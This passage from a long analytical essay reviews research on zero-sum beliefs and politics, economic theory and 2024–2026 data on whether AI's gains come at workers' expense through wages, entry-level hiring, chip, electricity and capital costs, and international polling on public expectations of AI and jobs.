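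The evidence for 2024 is thinner still. Khan, Hei and colleagues surveyed 125 Americans for *Zero-sum social identity, not zero-sum economic beliefs, explain voting preference*. Zero-sum beliefs about social identity, such as race, predicted a vote for Trump over Kamala Harris even with ideology held constant, but zero-sum beliefs about wealth did not. With so few respondents and only two statements measuring economic beliefs, the study could easily have missed an economic effect. Still, the two kinds of belief were almost unrelated in this sample, which is a reason to be wary of predicting votes from a single general score.

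People who hold zero-sum beliefs are also more likely to support spending on national defence, gun rights and legal abortion. Chinoy and colleagues report these links in a footnote and leave the explanation to future research. The link with defence is the easiest to understand, because military strength is largely relative, and a person who thinks other countries prosper at America's expense has a reason to want more of it. The links with both gun rights and abortion rights are harder to explain. A tendency to agree with survey statements might produce this mixture, so the defence result is only weak evidence of how zero-sum thinkers would view a contest with China over AI.

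### Results from other countries

In the World Values Survey, Chinoy and colleagues again found that people who thought others get rich only at someone's expense were more likely to want equal incomes and a government that provides for everyone. They were also more likely to want a ban on immigration and to object to immigrant neighbours, but these links were weaker, as one would expect, because the question was about wealth, which has more to do with redistribution than with immigration.

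Zero-sum beliefs are only weakly linked to political views. Within a given country and survey, respondents at the zero-sum end of the scale placed themselves only about half a point further left on a ten-point political scale than those at the other end. *(Not) Everyone can be a winner* (Strang and Schaube, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.13 between zero-sum belief and support for equalising incomes in the same survey, so the two share less than 2 percent of their variation.

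The link between left-leaning views and zero-sum beliefs about wealth also varies by country. When Davidai and Ongis analyzed 55 countries separately, right-leaning people saw wealth as less zero-sum in 31 of them, with differences that were at least marginally significant. There was no significant relationship in 23 countries, and in one, right-leaning people saw wealth as significantly more zero-sum.

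### Beliefs that suit one's side

The general index measures zero-sum belief as an outlook that people bring to politics. Davidai and Ongis argue that people's politics also determine when they adopt it. They found that liberals are more zero-sum about things that uphold the status quo, and conservatives about things that challenge it. Their most informative experiments kept the subject the same and changed only who was gaining.

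In one of these, 197 Americans read about pay and profits. Some rated statements claiming, for example, that employees who demand higher wages take them out of the employer's profit. Conservatives agreed with these more than liberals did (the correlation between conservatism and zero-sum belief was 0.44). Others rated statements that employers who demand higher profits take them out of wages. Liberals agreed with these slightly more than conservatives did, but the correlation of −0.17 fell just short of statistical significance. Logically, the two sets of statements describe the same conflict. The reversal was clearer in an experiment on race relations, which used statements on subjects such as positions of power and college admissions. The correlation was 0.35 for statements that Black people gain at White people's expense and −0.33 for statements that White people gain at Black people's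 expense.

These results help explain a puzzle in the larger survey, where Democrats were more zero-sum than Republicans about ethnic groups. When Davidai and Ongis asked whether less discrimination against minorities meant more against White people, conservatives were much more zero-sum. The larger survey asks only about "one ethnic group" becoming richer, so respondents must imagine which one. Democrats may think of White Americans, while Republicans may think of minorities or no particular group.

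Ideology is far from a complete explanation. About 73 percent of liberals fitted the pattern that Davidai and Ongis predicted, but only 57 percent of conservatives did. Another survey study, *Taxing the rich*, sorted respondents into seven groups by their overall pattern of answers about the economy. The largest group, with 29 percent of the population, leaned weakly towards positive-sum views, and no group was consistently zero-sum. Most people who score high on a general index probably do so because they hold several separate zero-sum beliefs, which may have different sources.

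### Does the belief come before the policy view?

If people choose their zero-sum beliefs to fit their politics, the regression coefficients are weak evidence of what would happen if those beliefs changed. A voter who dislikes immigration for cultural reasons may start saying that immigrants take jobs, since that argument is more respectable. The regression would give the same β if fear about jobs had come first.

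Davidai and Ongis show how hard it is to separate zero-sum beliefs from policy views. Among about 100 participants, the belief that wealth is zero-sum had a correlation of −0.66 with acceptance of inequality. Adding this belief to a model that already included ideology raised the share of variation explained from 32 to 53 percent. In a similar study of immigration, the share rose from 45 to 60 percent. These links are much stronger than those in the national survey, mainly because the belief and the policy concern the same subject. But the closer the two questions are, the more likely they are to measure the same opinion, since saying that the rich got their money at others' expense is already a way of objecting to inequality.

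The wording experiments don't show whether ideology shapes zero-sum beliefs or the reverse, because the researchers could randomise the statements but not people's ideology. A conservative might have studied the matter and concluded that profits pay for investment and new jobs while wage demands do not, and would then give the same answers as someone engaged in motivated reasoning.

Zero-sum beliefs vary with family history, such as where a respondent's grandparents grew up. Views on taxes cannot have changed that history, so at least part of the belief probably came before the policy views. But the effects of family history are small, and families may pass on opinions about taxes directly.

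Strang and Schaube provide better evidence for the fairness channel. In their laboratory experiment, two workers moved sliders on a screen for up to 12 minutes, and each had a chance to win €6. In the zero-sum version, exactly one of them could win. In the other version, the workers' results were independent, so both, one or neither could win. A third participant then saw the outcome and could move money between the two. The researchers compared only cases in which one worker had won and the other had not, so the inequality was the same in both versions. Where effort affected the result, the third participants redistributed more when one worker could win only if the other lost. A survey of the US public about imaginary employees gave the same result.

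In another version of the experiment, working harder raised a worker's own chance of winning and lowered the other's, but separate draws meant that both could still win. The third participants redistributed less than in the zero-sum version, and about as little as when the workers did not compete. They apparently cared more that somebody had to lose than that one worker had reduced the other's chances. This fits a concern for fairness better than a wish to correct a harm.

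Beliefs about harm can also affect policy views. *The Consequences of Inequality*, a working paper based on two surveys of 6,731 Americans in total, used videos to change respondents' beliefs about whether inequality causes social damage such as crime or weaker democratic institutions. This changed their support for redistribution. However, a person can believe that inequality damages society as a whole without thinking that the rich took anything from the poor.

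Only one of these experiments tried to change zero-sum belief in general. Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, asked 2,116 British adults to recall either a time when one person's success required another's failure or a time when several people succeeded together. Participants then imagined being a neighbourhood leader, a chief executive and a trade official, and chose what to do in each role from options that fitted the same theme. The zero-sum version raised a general index of zero-sum belief by 0.25 standard deviations. It also reduced the share who gave any of a £1 bonus to an anti-poverty charity working abroad from 83 to 76 percent.

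Stated support for global redistribution did not clearly change, though the estimate was slightly negative. Yet in the same data, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs supported it more, as in the American survey. Balietti and Marino-Fages conclude that such correlations should not be interpreted as cause and effect.

Their caution is sound, but the experiment was too small to show that the belief has no effect. If support rose with zero-sum belief as steeply as it does in the American data, an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in the belief would raise support by only about 0.1 points on the ten-point scale, less than the margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. Global redistribution is also an unusual case, because most British households would pay for it. The role-playing may also have put participants in a competitive mood as well as changing their beliefs.

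The experiments support the claim that seeing a particular outcome as zero-sum leads people to want to redistribute it, but the causal evidence for a general zero-sum mindset is much weaker. A stronger test would be to follow the same people for several years and record whether their beliefs or their policy views changed first. A party leader's reversal on trade would be especially useful, because researchers could see whether supporters adopted the new policy before changing their minds about who gains from trade.

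### Voting as if politics were zero-sum

Voters who don't have a zero-sum outlook may also reject a policy that benefits most people. In *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025) show how this can happen when rational voters know that a policy is positive-sum but are unsure who will gain from it.

In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a reform. Two of them will gain 2 each and the third will lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. The total gain is 1, so each voter gains 1/3 on average. If nobody knew more than this, all three would vote in favour. But suppose each has a small chance of privately learning whether she will win or lose, and that voters who learn nothing vote against.

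Ann does not know whether she will win or lose from the reform. Her vote matters only if the other two split. In that case, the one voting in favour must have learned that she will win, while the one voting against has probably learned nothing, like Ann. That leaves one winning place, which Ann has about an even chance of getting. An even chance of gaining 2 or losing 3 is worth −½, so she votes against. The same reasoning applies to any uninformed voter, so the original supposition that uninformed voters vote against is self-fulfilling. If each voter has a 10 percent chance of learning her fate, the reform passes only when both winners have learned that they will win, which happens 1 percent of the time.

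Ann fears that other people's support for the reform is bad news for her. Ali and colleagues call this zero-sum thinking, even though Ann knows that the reform creates more than it destroys. She would count as a positive-sum thinker in a survey on whether wealth can grow, but she would still vote against the reform.

The result depends on what voters can learn. If the number of winners is uncertain, someone else's good news may mean that the reform is better for everybody, which should make Ann more favourable to it. In this model, the problem therefore comes from information about who is first in line for the gains, not from information about total gains, such as a forecast of economic growth. Large losses for the losers make the problem more likely. By this logic, news that AI has enriched a few companies could turn uncertain voters against it, even if a forecast of higher national output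 would reassure them.

The model assumes that voters work out what it would mean for their own vote to break a tie, which few people do. It also has a second equilibrium, in which all uninformed voters support the reform and it passes. Which outcome occurs depends on how voters expect one another to vote, and the model does not explain those expectations.

Political leaders and the media are one possible source of zero-sum beliefs. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) models how such outlooks spread and finds that media platforms can greatly increase polarisation when they send persuasive messages to audiences sorted by outlook. Its real-world examples include Trump's argument that immigrants take jobs from the native-born and the Brexit slogan "Take Back Control", which implied that money sent to the European Union was simply lost to Britain.

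## Whether AI's gains come at workers' expense

Whether AI's owners gain at workers' expense depends on what AI does to wages, jobs and profits. Economists have a theory of how machines affect pay, and they can compare it with about four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### How automation affects pay

The standard theory comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines take over a task, workers lose the income from it, which is called the displacement effect. But firms use machines because they are cheaper than workers. Lower costs leave customers with more to spend, and some of that spending goes to tasks that people still do. This productivity effect raises pay. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such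 as programming computers, and these restore some of the income that workers lost.

The net effect on average pay depends on the labour share s, output Y and the number of workers L:

average pay = s × Y / L

If the workforce stays the same size, the ratio of new to old average pay is (s₁/s₀) × (Y₁/Y₀), where s is the labour share and Y is output. Pay falls when this product is below 1. In the first section's example, output rises 10 percent and the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.50, so the product is 0.917 and average pay falls 8.3 percent. With output unchanged, that fall in the labour share would cut pay by a sixth, and output would have to rise by a fifth to make up for it.

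| Case | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | |
| Main example | 110 | 0.50 | 55 | −8.3% |
| More productive AI | 120 | 0.50 | 60 | 0 |
| Less productive AI | 102 | 0.50 | 51 | −15% |
| Main example with new tasks for people | 110 | 0.55 | 60.5 | +0.8% |

In a simple version of the theory, each task always receives the same share of total spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. If AI takes over 10 tasks in every 100, the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.50 however good the AI is. If the AI does those tasks only 20 percent more cheaply than people did, it saves about 2 percent of all costs, so output rises by about 2 percent and average pay falls by 15 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so technologies". More productive AI would be better for workers who lose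 the same tasks, because it would raise output more while lowering the labour share by the same amount.

Average pay can also hide job losses. If 10 of 100 workers in the main example lost their jobs and the other 90 shared the 55 units, average pay among those still working would rise from 0.60 to 0.61 units.

### Output, profits and the labour share so far

The best AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The use of AI in the economy lags far behind its capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They think AI will probably have large effects on productivity in time, but that its effects so far are small.

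Most of what AI has added to US output has come from building it, not from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the boom in data centres. He found that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to US output. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rose, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

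Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he calls "debatable and not large". He also stresses that it comes from a single model. Still, it means that spending on AI has so far slightly raised overall demand for workers, though that spending could stop if investors lose confidence.

Workers' share of income nevertheless fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Corporate profits took a record share in the same quarter, according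 to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

These figures match the zero-sum account, but most of the fall in workers' share of income happened before ChatGPT existed, so the timing does not fit AI as the main cause. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that workers' share in nonfarm businesses was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and 53.7 percent in early 2026, with most quarters since 2010 between 54 and 57 percent. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001 in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

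Pay can rise even when labor's share of output falls. The drop from 66.2 to 53.7 percent would have lowered average pay by 19 percent if output per hour had stayed the same, but a 23 percent rise in output per hour would have offset that. US output per hour more than tripled over those 65 years, so average pay rose a great deal, though by less than it would have with a constant share.

Workers' gains in purchasing power have been smaller recently. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labour cost per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together, these figures imply that hourly pay grew at a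 rate of about 2.9 percent. Prices were rising by more than the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target, so workers gained little purchasing power from an unusually productive quarter.

AI probably explains little of that productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup mostly to things that happened before generative AI spread, and the economist Gregory Daco takes the same view in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

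The clearest gains from AI have gone to shareholders. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices reflect the future profits investors expect, which could come from new products, higher prices or replacing workers. The rise in share prices therefore doesn't show that workers have already been made worse off.

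### Jobs and entry-level hiring

The strongest evidence of displacement concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

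Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and they adjusted headcount rather than base pay. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Older colleagues don't seem to have gained what younger workers lost. In the exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent, which is within the range of growth in less exposed occupations. If AI did reduce the hiring of young people, the savings probably went to employers or their customers.

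Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees cuts the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is not statistically significant. However, the adjustment for education may remove part of a real effect. AI is particularly good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, so jobs that need degrees may be the most at risk.

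Rising interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after rates rose in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for such factors, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. The SIEPR economists consider AI a more plausible cause from then on, because the systems had improved and more firms were using them.

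Other studies find no effect. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compared occupations with different exposure to AI and found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs as AI spread. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement, although workers on average put their chance of losing their jobs to AI within two years at 20 percent. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In a large Danish study that the review also covers, AI changed how workers spent their time but not their employment, hours or earnings.

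Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for job losses from AI among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree, the group where they should be easiest to find. In the summer of 2026, unemployment in this group did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one as unemployed did not change these results.

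This result and the payroll findings can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a shop manager counts as employed, and one who went back to university is not in Fairlie and Wu's sample. Young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew, but their total employment in the payroll data still fell by about 2 percent. On this reading, AI has so far kept young people out of particular careers more often than it has kept them out of work altogether. A household survey is also less precise than millions of payroll records, and could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

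The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that firms using AI intensively had about as many employees as one would expect based on other firms.

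SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6 percent said they had found a job that AI had created, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. But 3 percent is fewer than 40 people, and the question about lost jobs doesn't cover anyone who was never hired.

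Some workers may be able to claim part of the gains. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, workers who felt most strongly that AI had made them more productive had a 14 percent likelihood of being more ready to ask for a raise because of it, compared with about 3 percent for neutral workers. The group that felt most strongly made up only 6 percent of the sample.

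The loss of junior work could matter more later. Researchers at WashU surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans, most of whom agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills for more advanced ones. If firms give those tasks to AI, each firm saves money now, but all may find fewer experienced people to hire in ten years. That would hurt employers as well as workers, so it would be closer to a negative-sum outcome than to a transfer from workers to employers.

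### Competition for chips, electricity and capital

AI companies also compete with households as buyers. A new memory-chip factory takes years to build, so when data centres order more chips, other buyers get fewer or pay more. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, found that demand from AI had pushed up memory-chip prices and that the increase was feeding into the prices of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues found that chip and software prices had risen enough to raise headline inflation, though some of the rise in software prices may reflect new AI features. A family that pays more for a laptop is therefore right to think it is losing out to AI companies. Part of its loss is a gain for chip makers, which gives them a strong reason to build more factories, and the shortage should ease when they do.

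For electricity, the outcome depends on who pays for the grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, which 100,000 households share at $1,000 each. A new data centre then uses as much power as 25,000 households.

| Situation | Fixed cost per household |
|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 |
| Spare capacity is enough, and everyone pays by use | $800 |
| New plants and lines cost $40 million a year, and everyone pays by use | $1,120 |
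| The data centre pays the $40 million and its share of the old costs | $800 |
| The data centre pays only the $40 million | $1,000 |

The same data centre can lower or raise household bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and how regulators divide the costs. Fuel prices also matter, because a grid that is short of power has to run its most expensive plants more often. No single figure for what data centres add to electricity bills could therefore apply everywhere. The effect on grid connections is simpler. If a data centre reserves the last of a substation's capacity, a nearby factory or housing estate has to wait until the utility builds more.

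Borrowers also compete with AI for capital. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment elsewhere. Furman's figures are consistent with this. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, construction of business and public buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell 13 percent after adjusting for costs. AI may not explain all of this, since remote work has also reduced the need for offices. But Furman points out that the US economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, so extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates and makes borrowing more expensive for people who want to build or buy homes.

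This pressure could last for years. According to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. The AI boom is more likely to take resources from other industries than a boom that comes when an economy has idle workers and cheap credit.

### If AI could do every task

The evidence so far comes from a period when firms used AI lightly, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly all work. Economists disagree about that case, including whether it is likely. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Acemoglu's view from 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" given the tasks AI models were then meant to perform. Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, sees potential for massive productivity gains. AI has improved so much since 2024 that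 estimates limited to the tasks of that time are probably too low, although slow adoption may still keep the gains modest for some years.

The deeper disagreement is about pay. Past technologies created new tasks for people, which is the best historical reason to expect wages to recover. If AI can also do the new tasks, that effect disappears. If labour's share of output fell from 0.60 to 0.05, output would have to grow twelvefold to keep average pay where it was.

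In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show that wages can keep rising if some work always remains too complex to automate. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they may start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Restrepo, taking up the same question in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), concludes that the labour share would approach zero, while pay would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work. That could still be a good wage if computing power were scarce and valuable, but it would be very low if computing power became cheap.

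In all of these models, total output could be enormous. The change would be positive-sum even if wages collapsed, but people without capital would then depend on acquiring a share of it or on transfers.

### Which beliefs hold up

A gain from AI need not be someone else's loss. In a call-centre study described in SIEPR's review, an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, and novices about 30 percent more. Customers got more help from the same hours of work. But if the number of calls were fixed, novices working 30 percent faster could handle them with 23 percent fewer people. Whether jobs are lost depends on demand, and the early signs are mildly encouraging. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that US executives attributed their gains from AI mainly to innovation and higher demand, not to cutting costs.

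The claim that AI has made American workers as a whole poorer by taking their jobs is also false in 2026. There is better evidence that AI has hurt people in their early twenties who want to enter occupations exposed to it, though nobody has yet separated its share of their losses from that of interest rates. AI's gains do come at the expense of people who buy memory chips, until supply catches up.

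The belief that AI's owners will gain at workers' expense is a prediction that may or may not come true. Competing AI companies would pass more of the savings on to customers, while a few dominant firms could keep them as profit. Governments influence the outcome through competition law, taxes, and rules on who pays for the power grid.

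## Who the public thinks gains and loses from AI, and whom it blames

Polls in 2026 suggest that many Americans expect AI to grow the economy but also eliminate jobs. They expect a positive-sum change with losers, like the main example in the first section, so their worry is not strictly a zero-sum belief. It may turn people against AI just as much as a zero-sum belief would, and researchers can't distinguish the two using most polls.

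### More growth and fewer jobs

The news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults online in October 2026 for a new monthly index of opinion on AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the results as net scores, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The statement that AI will lead to faster economic growth scored +10, the only positive score among the six items. The statement that AI will create more jobs scored −30.4. The other four items covered quality of life, society, and support for AI development and new data centres.

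These scores describe the public as a whole, so they don't show how many individuals expect both growth and job losses. If 45 percent agreed that AI would bring growth and 35 percent disagreed, while 20 percent agreed that it would create jobs and 50 percent disagreed, the results would roughly match the published scores. The people who expected growth and the people who doubted the jobs could then, in principle, be entirely separate groups. Some overlap is almost certain, but its size is unknown. Someone can also doubt that AI will create jobs without expecting it to destroy them.

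The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults more directly about jobs in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Five percent expected more jobs, 10 percent expected little difference, and 14 percent were unsure. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, 79 percent expected fewer jobs within ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Gallup's figure is higher despite the shorter period, so the difference probably comes from how the questions were worded and which answers were offered.

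Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs has grown fastest among young adults. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years in Pew's surveys and from 62 to 75 percent in one year in Gallup's. The two pollsters asked different questions and found nearly the same change, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of either survey.

The evidence that Americans expect AI to bring growth is weaker. In a February 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* describes a December 2025 poll of 1,800 registered voters in which 45 percent thought AI would make the economy worse. Opinion may have improved since then, but the wording of the questions could also explain the difference. "Economic growth" refers to total output, while many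 people judge "the economy" by how easily they can find work and pay their bills, so a person could expect both faster growth and a worse economy without contradiction.

The most direct question about who will gain from AI comes from Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, which worked with the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,533 US adults in the workforce in June 2026. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51 percent thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, and 6 percent thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. One in seven expected it to benefit nobody.

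The 51 percent expected owners to gain, but they could have expected workers either to lose or to stay where they are. On another question in the survey, two thirds of respondents expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, rather than better by taking over repetitive tasks and helping with harder ones. But respondents who expected AI to eliminate some jobs and improve the rest had to choose one of those two answers.

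To identify a zero-sum belief about AI, a survey would have to ask the same person whether AI will raise total output, whether workers will end up with less than they have now, and whether the owners' gains will cause that loss. The last question is needed because a person can expect a recession to cut wages while AI companies prosper, without thinking that the companies' gains come at workers' expense.

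### People's own jobs and everyone else's

Most American workers think AI is affecting the job market, but far fewer think it is affecting their own job. For *It's You, Not Me* (2026), the Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank, surveyed 2,632 employed adults between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 62.9 percent agreed that AI was affecting the job market overall, and 13 percent disagreed. Only 27 percent agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 47 percent disagreed. The table gives the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

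| Education | AI is affecting my own job | AI is affecting the job market |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | +1.0 | +60.8 |
| College degree | −9.0 | +62.4 |
| Some college | −28.7 | +47.9 |
| High school or less | −34.7 | +33.7 |
| All employed respondents | −20.0 | +49.9 |

Psychologists have long found that people are more optimistic about their own prospects than about others', which may account for part of the gap. But the two answers don't contradict each other. If AI were affecting only the 27 percent of workers who said it was affecting their jobs, the other 73 percent would be right about their own jobs, and everyone would be right to say that it was affecting the job market. The word "affecting" also covers both good and bad effects.

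Workers without a college education were the least likely to tell the Philadelphia Fed that AI was affecting them, but less educated workers in Groundwork Collaborative's survey were also less optimistic about its future effects. Nineteen percent of workers with a high school education thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 46 percent of those with a college degree. Lower-paid workers were more fearful about what AI would do to their jobs, and 10 percent of those earning under $50,000 expected it to replace their jobs altogether, compared with 5 percent of high earners. Twelve percent of Black workers expected outright replacement, compared with 4 percent of White workers.

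Both results make sense if educated workers already use AI and have found it helpful, while less educated workers have had little contact with it and expect it to replace them. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports similar fears from a poll by Merit America, a nonprofit that promotes workforce training. Merit America had an obvious interest in another of the poll's findings, that 86 percent of respondents would take part in free training.

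People also worry more when the question includes their families. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty (2026), 53 percent of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work, and 37 percent did not. This figure should be higher than one about the respondent's job alone, because in a two-earner household either job could prompt the worry.

The same effect helps explain a result from *Youth poll* (2026), a survey by Axios and the polling company Generation Lab. It found that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. In the survey of workers described in the previous section, only about 3 percent said this had happened to them. But if a respondent thinks of ten people, themselves included, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of having lost a job to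 AI, the chance that at least one of them has is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. A small number of job losses can therefore give a large share of people a personal example, whether or not they are right about why a friend was dismissed.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI and jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's survey of 37 countries. Across those countries, a median of 46 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more, 13 percent expected little difference and 25 percent were unsure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. The table combines the job figures with inequality figures from the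 Russian news agency APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026).

| Country | Expect fewer jobs (%) | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 54 |
| Australia | 76 | 52 |
| United States | 71 | 46 |
| Greece | 68 | 42 |
| Canada | 61 | 41 |

In each of these countries, the share of people who expected fewer jobs was at least 20 percentage points higher than the share who expected more inequality. Many people may not have thought about inequality, or may expect well-paid office workers to lose the most, which could narrow the income gap for a time. So more people fear job losses than believe the rich will profit from them, and someone would have to hold both views to have a zero-sum belief about AI and income.

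The lower figures in poorer countries partly reflect uncertainty. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure" than "fewer jobs". Of the Americans who expected either more or fewer jobs, about 93 percent expected fewer. The medians suggest that the same figure for a typical country is roughly 84 percent, a much smaller gap than the one between 71 and 46 percent when all respondents are counted. Nigeria is the exception, with 27 percent expecting more jobs and 26 percent expecting fewer.

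People elsewhere are also calmer about their own jobs. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 61 countries in late 2025 and early 2026, 36 percent worried that AI could replace their job and 46 percent did not, according to the Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) had earlier found over 9,000 workers in nine countries to be more hopeful. More of them thought that robots and AI could improve their pay, safety and autonomy than thought the technology could harm them.

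People can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In a 32-country survey, Ipsos (2026) found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52 percent) and the most likely to be excited about it (56 percent). Those figures add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent of people under 35 were both.

### Losing control or standing to machines

Some people resent machines because they think a machine's autonomy comes at the expense of their own, a concern that has little to do with pay. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis studied this belief in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, defining autonomy as the capacity to start and carry out actions independently. They ran two surveys of representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 participants in all. Most respondents held the belief, and the experiments showed that it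 made people less willing to adopt new technology.

Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis (2023) argue in *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products*, an earlier account of the research, that people are usually mistaken to believe a product's autonomy reduces their own. A robot vacuum cleaner that decides when to clean takes one small decision from its owner, but it also gives the owner more control over the day by saving an hour to spend on something else.

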